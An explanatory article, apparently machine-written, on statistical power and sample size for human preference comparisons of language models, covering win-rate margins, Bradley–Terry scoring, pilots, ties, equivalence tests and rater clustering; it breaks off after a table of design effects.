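# Statistical power and sample size in preference data collection for language models

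## What preference comparisons are for and what sample size controls

To collect preference data for language models, a company or research group has people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, gathering thousands or even millions of these choices. Evaluators use the choices to find out which of several models people prefer. Developers use them to train a reward model, which predicts human preference and replaces human judges while a chatbot trains against it. Each choice takes someone's time and is partly chance, since another person might well have picked the other response, so whoever commissions the data has to decide how many choices to collect. Statisticians make that decision using power, the probability that a study of a given size detects a real difference.

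### One comparison from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater, who read both answers, preferred GPT-4's. The dataset stores the prompt, the two responses and one bit recording which response the rater preferred. That bit would be the same whether the rater cared about the fact, the length or the caution.

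Preference comparisons are collected in different ways. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types in a prompt and sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The visitor can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Raters who label training data often use a finer scale. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which rules out ties because it has an even number of points. Anthropic's researchers still reduced each rating to a binary choice before training on it. Lambert also points out that the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the other one.

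One reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores is that comparisons seem to keep their meaning better over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked about 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which are absolute judgments, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes.

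### The same record, two different unknowns

In evaluation, preference comparisons are used to estimate a win rate, the probability p that a random comparison favours one given model over the other. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measures the difference between models by the preference margin, δ = p − 0.5, so a model that wins 56% of comparisons has a margin of 6 percentage points. Lee discards ties and describes this as the best case, because ties carry no information about which model is preferred. With more than two models, the goal is usually to rank them.

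In training, preference comparisons are used to estimate a function that scores any response to any prompt, including prompts and responses that no rater has seen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, where the competitors are models, from reward modelling, where each competitor is a single response to a single prompt. The goal in reward modelling is to predict the results of comparisons that were never made.

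How much data is enough depends heavily on whether the comparisons are used to evaluate models or to train a reward model. Comparing two models requires an estimate of one number. Even the simplified reward model that Liu and colleagues use for exposition has one coefficient for each feature that the underlying language model extracts, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model supplies 4,096 features. In practice, developers usually adjust the whole network. Evaluators usually want a win rate with a small error, while reward model developers usually want accurate predictions on comparisons kept out of training, and can plot that accuracy against the number of training comparisons to get a learning curve. A learning curve has no null hypothesis, so textbook power analysis applies much more directly to evaluation than to training.

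A single project often needs preference comparisons both to train a model and to evaluate it. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts trained a reward model. Raters then compared the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of cases, plus or minus 3 points.

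### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on either problem starts from the same formula, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Give each competitor a score s. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

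To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −ln P(chosen response over rejected response)

If the rater in the example chose the higher-scoring response, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, which is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one. A careless choice therefore has the most effect when the reward model had correctly assigned a high probability to the other response.

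The same arithmetic applies to evaluation, with models in place of responses. A score difference of 0.2 between two models corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

Twenty language models form 190 pairs, each with its own win rate. The Bradley–Terry model can describe them all with 19 free numbers only because it assumes one consistent ordering. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the counterexample. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their preferences. Collecting more comparisons would then make the estimated scores more precise, but would not correct the model's false assumption.

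### Standard error, significance and power

Count each comparison as 1 if the rater prefers model B and 0 if not. A single such result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the win rate that a study observes and the true one. When p is near one half, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the standard error is

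0.5 / √n

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 0.5 points for 10,000. It changes little with the exact win rate in this range. At a win rate of 60%, for example, it is 4.9 points for 100 comparisons. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, halving it takes four times as many.

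A significance test compares the observed win rate with what chance would produce if the two models were equal. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability that the test finds a difference when there is none. With 1,000 comparisons, a result is significant at that level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 percentage points, from 50%.

Now suppose that the models do differ, and that the true win rate is 52%. The observed advantage will be significant only if the observed win rate exceeds 53.1%, which happens about a quarter of the time. The study's power against a 2-point margin is therefore about 25%. Power always depends on the assumed difference, so a claim that a study had high power is incomplete unless it specifies that difference.

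The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations* that power reaches 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. For 1,000 comparisons, this is 4.4 percentage points, or a win rate of 54.4%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect when the size of the test set is already fixed. Otherwise, one chooses a margin worth detecting and solves for the number of comparisons, n, which grows with the inverse square of that margin.

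### What a small study gets wrong

The obvious risk of a small sample is missing a real difference. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) imagine two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B, which is a big gap for a model comparison. A sample of 100 people will show a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time.

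The second risk is that a small study that does find a significant preference can exaggerate it. With 25 people, the usual two-sided test requires at least 18 of them, or 72%, to prefer B. The true figure is 65%, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the preference. The average significant result is 76%, which is 26 points above an even split, while the true figure is only 15 points above. With 100 people, the threshold drops to 61%, so a significant result no longer has to be an overestimate, and the average is about 66.5%.

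Gelman and Carlin call this overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error, and call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. They show that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. For 1,000 independent comparisons and a 5% significance level, their calculation gives these figures:

| True win rate | Power | Average exaggeration of the margin, if significant | Wrong model ahead, if significant |
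|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 3.8 times | 5% |
| 52% | 24% | 2.0 times | 0.3% |
| 53% | 47% | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 54.4% | 80% | 1.1 times | practically never |

Suppose a developer tests ten small changes to a model with 1,000 comparisons each, and each change truly adds 1 point to the win rate. About one of the ten will come out significant, and it will appear to add nearly 4 points. The developer will keep that change, discard nine equally good ones, and see the gain shrink in the next test. Sign errors look like a smaller worry for preference studies of this size, since they require a true margin of a point or less.

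Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these two error rates do little to help anyone design or interpret a study. They would rather test against a smallest effect of interest than against exactly zero, and report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could have reached significance. For 1,000 comparisons, that is the 53.1% above. The critical value is more practical here because it follows from n alone, whereas an exaggeration factor requires a guess at the unknown true margin. Lakens et al. object to the choice of statistic but accept that selective reporting of significant results inflates effects.

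One common mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof that the models are equally good. Lee warns against this because the budget may have been too small to detect the margin. Another is to keep collecting comparisons until the result is significant. Card and colleagues note that this always produces a significant result eventually, even with identical models, so the 5% significance level holds only if the experimenter fixes n beforehand or uses a stopping rule designed for repeated checks.

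### "How many" of what?

So far, n has been the number of comparisons, treated as if they were interchangeable. A thousand comparisons could be 1,000 prompts with one rater each, 100 prompts with ten raters each, or a single rater judging the whole set. The formula 0.5/√n gives 1.6 points in every case, but it can be badly wrong when many judgments share a prompt or a rater.

In Card and colleagues' hypothetical population, each person always prefers the same system and the 65% is a share of people, so a hundred answers from one person would amount to a single observation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, uses participants rather than choices as the sample size in its power analysis. Its 34 participants each made several choices between a personalised response and an alternative. The analysis found that about 32 people are enough to detect a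 true preference rate of 74%. The observed rate was 62%, which is only 1.4 standard errors above chance for 34 independent observations, so the paper treats the result as descriptive.

Sample size also includes the number of responses per question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a worked example by Miller (2024), based on automated tests rather than human preferences, in which sampling more responses to the same questions cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra responses average out the randomness in what a model writes, but not the randomness in which questions are in the test. Extra labels on the same pair of responses average out only disagreement among raters about that pair. How to split a budget among prompts, responses and labels depends on how strongly judgments cluster by prompt and by rater.

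The size of a training set is ambiguous in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four ranked responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so their 33,000 prompts correspond to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, made by a few dozen people. The number of comparisons overstates the amount of independent data, because each response appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs and treated them as separate examples, this repetition caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem.

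## How many comparisons it takes to tell two models apart

The number of comparisons needed to tell two models apart depends mainly on how far the true win rate is from 50%. Detecting a win rate of 65% takes about a hundred comparisons, while detecting one of 52% takes several thousand.

### Deriving the number

With n independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error is 0.5/√n, and significance at the 5% level requires an observed margin of more than 1.96 standard errors. The observed win rate varies around the true one, so if the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would reach significance only half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time requires a margin that is larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 90% power the extra distance is 1.28. With z for these distances,

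δ = (z for significance + z for power) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / 4δ²

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1.96/δ² comparisons for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90% power. Lee recommends using 90%. The 1.96 in the first formula matches the test's critical value only by coincidence.

| True win rate | Preference margin | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
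|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2 points | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 10 points | 197 | 263 |
| 65% | 15 points | 88 | 117 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so a true win rate of 51% takes about 19,600 at 80% power. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires a third more comparisons. The formula uses 0.25 for p(1 − p), which slightly overstates the requirement when the margin is large. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether language models favour their own answers when they grade medical responses. It calculates that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 114 observations, close to the 117 in the table.

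These numbers apply when raters see the two models' responses side by side. Evaluators sometimes compare each model with a common baseline instead and subtract the win rates, which takes far more data. Suppose the old model ties with the baseline and the new one beats it 57% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new model would also win 57% of direct comparisons with the old one, and 401 of those give 80% power. Comparing both models with the baseline takes about 1,600 comparisons in total for the same power, because each win rate has its own sampling error. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports 796 observations per group from the same kind of two-group calculation for 50% against 57%.

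### Simulation, for designs without a formula

The formula covers one test on independent, two-way choices. For anything more complicated, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The planner picks the statistical test they will use on the real data, then writes a short program that generates thousands of artificial datasets of size n under an assumed difference between the models and runs the test on each. Power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. If it is too low, the planner raises n and tries again. When 60% of people prefer model B, each artificial dataset is n flips of a biased coin, and the simulation gives roughly the same answer as the table.

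Simulation is more complicated when raters and prompts vary. For studies with rating scales, Card and colleagues needed seven quantities, including how much raters differ from one another, and they note that published papers rarely report such details. A simulation that treats all raters as identical may overestimate power. Planners can also define power differently. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) defined it as the probability of recovering a ranking of 24 systems, and set a minimum of 80 participants with 30 comparisons each.

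### How large real margins are

Using the formula requires an estimate of the margin. Lee measured margins in votes from Chatbot Arena and in human judgments from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts. Both datasets come from a 2023 paper, so the models are several generations old. The analysis covers 15 MT-Bench pairs and 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that picked a winner) per pair. The table shows the distribution of margins and how many comparisons each margin requires for 90% power.

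| | Arena margin | Comparisons | MT-Bench margin | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Median | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

In the median Arena pair, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, a lead that a few dozen comparisons would detect. Closer pairs need many more. Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) had margins of at most 10 points. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which requires 506 comparisons. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were that close, and their median margin of 3.7 points requires 1,878.

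This is very little data about close pairs. Even if the 34 pairs were a random sample, the true share of close ones could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. When Lee resampled the pairs to test the stability of the percentiles, the 10th percentile for the Arena ranged from 5.7 to 18.6 points, which corresponds to a range from about 810 comparisons down to 76. For MT-Bench it ranged from 0.7 to 23 points, or from more than 53,000 comparisons down to 50. Each margin is also an estimate, with a standard error of 3.5 points at 200 votes. The figure of 506 is best read as the number of comparisons the formula requires to detect a 7-point margin. How often developers face margins of that size is much less certain.

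Lee also argues that curated prompts, like those in MT-Bench, produce larger margins than the Arena's open-ended prompts. In random subsamples of 50 judgments, MT-Bench pairs were further from an even split than Arena pairs. But among the well-sampled pairs in the table, the MT-Bench margins are smaller at all three percentiles, so it seems premature to count on a curated benchmark to reduce the number of comparisons needed.

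Newer votes suggest that lopsided contests are less typical than Lee's median implies. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent Arena dataset of 140,000 votes. Across all pairs of 46 models, the preferred model won 63.7% of the time on average. That figure is probably a little high, because the same votes determine both which model counts as preferred and how often it won. Detecting a preference that strong with 90% power takes about 140 comparisons, five times as many as at Lee's median, and pairs closer than the average take more.

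The same analysis of images and code is weaker evidence than it looks. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, Lee compared pairs of image models on single prompts and found margins of at most 10 points in 710 of 5,016 cases (14.2%). In BigCodeArena, where raters can run the code that the models wrote, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) were that close. The median margins among these close cases were 4.5 points for images and 4.9 for code. The formula gives about 1,300 and 1,100 comparisons to tell models apart at those margins. The paper's figures, about 1,600 and 1,364, are higher than its formula implies.

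Some of these margins rest on as few as ten judgments. With ten judgments, a pair counts as close if the split is 5–5 or 6–4. If one model's true win rate against the other is 65%, the pair would still produce such a split 46% of the time, while two identical models would fail to produce one 34% of the time. The reported shares therefore reflect chance as well as real closeness. The code data also contain an unexplained discrepancy, since the ten models they cover can form only 45 pairs.

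### When fewer than 100 examples are enough

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* They had professional proofreaders rank news summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM on 100 articles from each of three news datasets. To test whether fewer articles would have been enough, they drew a thousand random samples of 25 and of 50 articles from each set of 100 and checked whether the same model came out ahead. They concluded that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer.

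The difference from Lee is mostly due to effect size. Seven of the nine win rates, from three models on three datasets, were between 68% and 90%. At 80% power, the formula requires only 61 comparisons for a win rate of 68% and 13 for one of 90%. So for most of these pairs, fewer than 100 examples are also enough under the formula.

The other two win rates were 54% and 58%, which require 1,227 and 307 comparisons. With one judgment for each of 100 articles, 54% is less than one standard error from an even split. Shaib and colleagues report that no sample of 50 reversed the winner, even for this pair. That is hard to believe, because samples of 50 from a 54–46 split should put the other model ahead fairly often. A more basic problem is that the small samples all come from the same 100 articles, so the procedure only measures agreement with the full set's result, which may be wrong. When the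 raters judged the same summaries as someone monitoring important world events would, the 54% fell to 47%. The task may have caused the change, but chance could easily produce it too.

### Why a small pilot is a poor guide

The required number depends on the margin, which is unknown beforehand, so Lee advises estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons and putting the estimate into the formula. In the paper's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons. That gives an estimated margin of 6 points, so the main study needs about 731 comparisons.

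The standard error of that pilot is 7 points, which is larger than the margin it was meant to measure. A 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the pilot has not established which model is better. If the true win rate is 70%, the main study needs 66 comparisons. If it is 52%, the study needs 6,568, and if it is 50%, no finite number is enough.

Suppose the true win rate is 55%, so that 90% power requires 1,051 comparisons. In about three out of ten pilots, one model will win at least 30 of the 50 comparisons, and the formula will give 263 or fewer. A main study of that size has at most a 37% chance of detecting the true margin. In roughly another quarter of pilots, the split will be 26–24 or closer, and the formula will give at least 6,568, or infinity if the split is even. More than half of all pilots would lead to a main study that is either less than a third or more than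 six times the right size.

In medical research, Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, points out that pilots become more misleading when researchers use them to decide both whether to run the main study and how large to make it. Researchers tend to continue after a promising pilot, and promising pilots are more likely to have overestimated the effect, so the main study comes out too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study, also found that trials planned from pilot estimates tend to be underpowered. It suggests 60 to 100 participants for estimating the rate of an event. That may be enough for a rate, but 100 comparisons give a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large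 for measuring a small difference from 50%.

Sim accepts pilots as a way to estimate a standard deviation, but preference studies hardly need one for that, because the standard deviation of a two-way choice near 50% is about 0.5. A pilot is more useful for finding out how often raters declare a tie, how long a comparison takes and whether the instructions make sense. It can also separate easy comparisons from hard ones. Among Arena pairs that ended with at least 200 votes, Lee found that the first 50 votes ranked the pairs by margin in nearly the same order as the final tally, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The rankings agreed because the margins ranged from almost nothing to more than 30 points. A pilot of that size does not help much in telling a 3-point margin from a 6-point one.

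### Planning for the smallest difference that matters

Sim instead separates the effect a study may find from the effect worth finding. Data can help estimate the first, but choosing the second requires a judgment about consequences. In medicine, the effect worth finding is the smallest improvement that would change how doctors treat patients. For a language model, it is the smallest win rate that would change what the developer does.

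Suppose a new model costs more to run, and the company would switch to it only if users preferred it at least 55% of the time. The company should then plan for a 5-point margin, which requires 1,051 comparisons at 90% power. If the true margin is larger, the study will almost certainly detect it. If it is only 2 points, the study will probably miss it, but the company would not switch for 2 points. A significant result would not prove that the win rate is at least 55%, because with 1,051 comparisons an observed win rate just above 53% is already significant, so the company should also look at the confidence interval.

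Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible effects. With 500 comparisons, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 6.3 points. A developer that wants to detect a 3-point effect needs more comparisons or has to accept that the study will probably be inconclusive.

Power is one of several bases for choosing the number of comparisons. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists six, including limited resources and planning for a desired accuracy. Planning for accuracy suits evaluators who want to estimate the win rate rather than test it against a threshold. A 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires 385 comparisons, one of plus or minus 3 points requires 1,068, and one of plus or minus 1 point requires 9,604. This calculation doesn't require a guess about the true margin. Evaluators can also use a sequential test, which lets them check the results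 after every comparison and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use one to rank models, so that pairs in which one model is much better need few comparisons.

### What ties do to the calculation

All the numbers so far count decisive comparisons. If a share t of judgments are ties and the evaluator drops them, reaching n decisive comparisons takes n/(1 − t) judgments. In Lee's Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among close ones. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties made up roughly 30–40% of votes in three other Arena datasets. To get the 1,051 decisive comparisons for a 55% win rate, an evaluator should expect to collect about 1,330 judgments at a tie rate of 21%, and about 1,620 at 35%.

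Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives the same total, n/(1 − t). This multiplies the margin by 1 − t, and it multiplies the variance by the same factor because a tie always contributes exactly one half. Lee's check on ties also counts them as half but shrinks only the margin, so it overstates how many extra comparisons ties require. For a pair at the 10th percentile, it raises the requirement from 186 comparisons to 300, an increase of 61%, when the correct increase is about 27%.

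Ties matter more for what the margin means. A model that wins 60% of decisive comparisons sounds clearly better, but if 90% of judgments are ties, raters prefer it in 6% of cases and its rival in 4%. Let d be the difference between these two percentages, here 2 points, and let s be the decisive share of judgments, here 10%. The formula then becomes

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² × s / d²

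which gives about 1,960 judgments for 80% power. Card and colleagues have an example with the same structure, in which two classifiers agree on 90% of test items and one is 2 points more accurate. In their simulations, 500 items gave about 25% power and 2,000 gave nearly 80%.

In this form, the formula shows that more ties can reduce the number of judgments a study needs. If the difference d stays at 2 points while the decisive share falls to 2.5%, only about 490 judgments are needed, because fewer opposing votes obscure the difference. If the decisive win rate stays the same instead, more ties increase the number of judgments needed. An evaluator who sets a smallest difference that matters should therefore say whether it applies to all judgments or only to decisive ones.

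A high tie rate may mean that two models are equally good, or just that the prompts were easy. Lee's data lend some support to the first explanation, since pairs with small margins had more ties (a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin). Tang and colleagues found hardly any such relationship in 106,000 Arena votes. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the largest gap between the models' ratings. The two findings may be compatible if Lee's small set of pairs includes more mismatched models. Tang and colleagues found that the prompt did predict ties. In a sample of 3,000 prompts that GPT-4.1 graded for difficulty and objectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. An evaluator could get more decisive votes by choosing harder prompts, but the win rate would then describe harder prompts than those that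 users actually type.

### How to show that two models are equally good

Suppose a new model wins 52% of 500 comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 47.6% to 56.4%, so the result is not significant. The models could be equal, or the new one could have a true win rate of 56%. Calculating the study's power afterwards from the observed 52% does not help because, as Card and colleagues explain, the result is only a transformation of the p-value and adds no information.

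An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models is smaller than a margin m, which the evaluator sets in advance as too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m, and the evaluator tries to reject it with two one-sided tests, one in each direction, at the 5% level. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies within m of an even split.

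With a margin of 5 points, any win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equivalent. If a model wins 51% of 1,000 comparisons, the 90% interval is 48.4% to 53.6%, which lies inside the limits, so the evaluator may call the models equivalent to within 5 points. If it wins 51% of 200 comparisons, the interval is 45.2% to 56.8%, which extends past 55%, so the result is inconclusive. The result from 1,000 comparisons would not support equivalence to within 3 points, because 53.6% is above the 53% limit.

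If the two models really are equal, showing equivalence within a margin m with 80% power takes

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² / 4m²

A margin of 5 points requires 857 comparisons, and a margin of 2 points requires 5,353. The second z is 1.28, the value for 90% power, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. If each fails 10% of the time, both succeed 80% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 in the equivalent formula, which yields only about 60% power, so the sample sizes in its tables are too small for the stated 80%. If the models are not exactly equal, a 5-point margin requires more comparisons, about 1,010 at a true win rate of 51% and about 1,720 at 52%.

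The margin is hard to justify. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the margin was 0.25 points on a five-point scale and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the paper could claim equivalence. It could not have done so with a margin of 0.2. For preference comparisons, the natural choice is again the smallest difference that would change a decision, and the evaluator has to fix it before seeing the votes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026)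 takes its margins from the data and reports only that differences above a certain size are ruled out, which is weaker than claiming equivalence.

Few claims of equality meet this standard, at least for compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. In the same paper, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, yet on nearly 18% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. A 50% win rate can also hide differences that cancel out. If raters strongly prefer one model for code and the other for essays, the models can be equal on average, but a user who only writes code should not treat them as interchangeable.

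## Dividing a budget between prompts and raters

The sample size calculations so far assume independent comparisons, but a few dozen raters often make all of them, and several may judge the same prompts. A rater who likes short answers will keep choosing the model that writes them, so that rater's fiftieth choice adds less information than a new rater's first. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to decide whether to spend it on more raters, more prompts or more labels for each prompt.

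### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If each rater makes m comparisons,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intra-class correlation ρ measures how alike one rater's choices are. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the comparisons can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, each rater always picks the same model, and only the number of raters matters.

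Suppose 20 raters make 50 comparisons each, and the correlation between judgments by the same rater, ρ, is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 290. The standard error of the win rate is 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.6, and the minimum detectable effect at 80% power rises from 4.4 points to 8.2. If the two models were equal, an evaluator who ignored the clustering would find a significant difference 29% of the time instead of 5%.

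When the overall win rate is near 50%, even a within-rater correlation (ρ) of 0.05 means that raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 11 points, so about a third of raters would prefer model B less than 39% or more than 61% of the time. An evaluator can look for this variation in the observed personal win rates. With 50 comparisons per rater, chance alone gives these a standard deviation of about 7 points, while a ρ of 0.05 raises it to about 13.

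Extra comparisons by the same raters add little to the effective sample size. If the 20 raters made 500 comparisons each, it would rise only from 290 to 385, and it can never exceed 400, the number of raters divided by ρ. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes 785 independent comparisons, so these 20 raters could never supply enough. Forty raters would have to make almost 1,000 comparisons each, while 77 raters would need to make only 20 each.

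There is little evidence on how large ρ is in real preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which applies the design effect to people who label training data, calls this an open question. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides a rough estimate for one kind of task. Seven English and psychology students each compared 60 pairs of short stories, with both stories in a pair written from the same premise. The pairs covered three match-ups between a reasoning model and an older or simpler one, with 140 choices per match-up. In one match-up, the students chose GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's 60% of the time.

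If those 140 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would be significantly ahead. A statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between story pairs gives an interval from 43.4% to 77.5%, about as wide as the interval from 32 independent comparisons. Across all match-ups, one student preferred the reasoning model 36.7% of the time and another 80% of the time. The study's median variance between raters corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1, twice the value in the example above. Seven raters are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and raters may well agree more about factual answers or code than about fiction, which is a matter of taste.

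Even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for an automated benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where the clusters are 14 academic subjects with about 860 questions each. Across nine pairs of closely ranked models, the median correlation was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mostly from a few subjects.

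### Four sources of variation

Judgments also cluster by prompt, because everyone who judges a prompt usually sees the same two responses. Suppose a study has P prompts, R raters and N comparisons, spread evenly, and let C be the number of different prompt–rater combinations. The variance of the observed win rate is then

variance = σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(rater)/R + σ²(interaction)/C + σ²(residual)/N

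Each σ² is a variance component, the variation in judgments due to one source. The prompt component is large if model B wins easily on some prompts and loses badly on others. The rater component is large if some people favour B regardless of the prompt. The interaction component covers raters' individual reactions to particular prompts, such as a programmer disliking B's answers only when they contain code. The residual is the inconsistency between one person's repeated judgments of the same pair.

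The four terms have different denominators, so what the evaluator buys determines which of them shrink:

| Extra spending | Terms that shrink |
|---|---|
| New prompts for the same raters | Prompt, interaction, residual |
| New raters for the same prompts | Rater, interaction, residual |
| New raters with new prompts | All four |
| Same raters judging the same pairs again | Residual only |

If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the prompt component also includes the luck of what the models happened to write.

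The rater term depends on the total number of raters in the study, and the number of raters per prompt does not appear in the formula. A study with one label per prompt can still have more raters than a study with ten labels per prompt, for example a thousand rather than ten. If the evaluator wants an overall win rate and prompts cost nothing, N comparisons give the most precise estimate when they cover N different prompts with one label each.

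### Measuring the components before the main study

Educational testers have long faced this problem with exams, where a student's mark depends on both the questions and the examiner. They use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI evaluation, describes two steps. A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variance components from data. A decision study (D-study) then puts those components into the variance formula to predict how precise other designs would be.

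For an invented example of the first step, suppose ten raters all judge the same 40 prompts, which makes 400 comparisons. An analysis of variance summarises the results as three mean squares: 0.7175 for raters, 0.4175 for prompts and 0.2175 for everything left over. The leftover variation also inflates the first two figures, so the evaluator subtracts it. The evaluator then divides by the number of judgments behind each average, which is 40 for a rater and 10 for a prompt:

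rater component = (0.7175 − 0.2175)/40 = 0.0125

prompt component = (0.4175 − 0.2175)/10 = 0.02

interaction and residual together = 0.2175

The components add up to 0.25, the variance of a single choice when the win rate is near 50%. The rater component is 5% of this total, so ρ is 0.05, as in the earlier example. The pilot cannot separate the interaction from the residual because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, that would require repeated judgments of the same combination. Most plans don't need to separate them, because raters rarely judge the same pair twice, and without repeats both components have the same denominator.

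In the second step, the evaluator uses these components to compare possible designs for the main study:

| Design | Comparisons | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, all judging the same 100 prompts | 1,000 | 4.1 points | 150 |
| 20 raters, all judging the same 50 prompts | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 201 |
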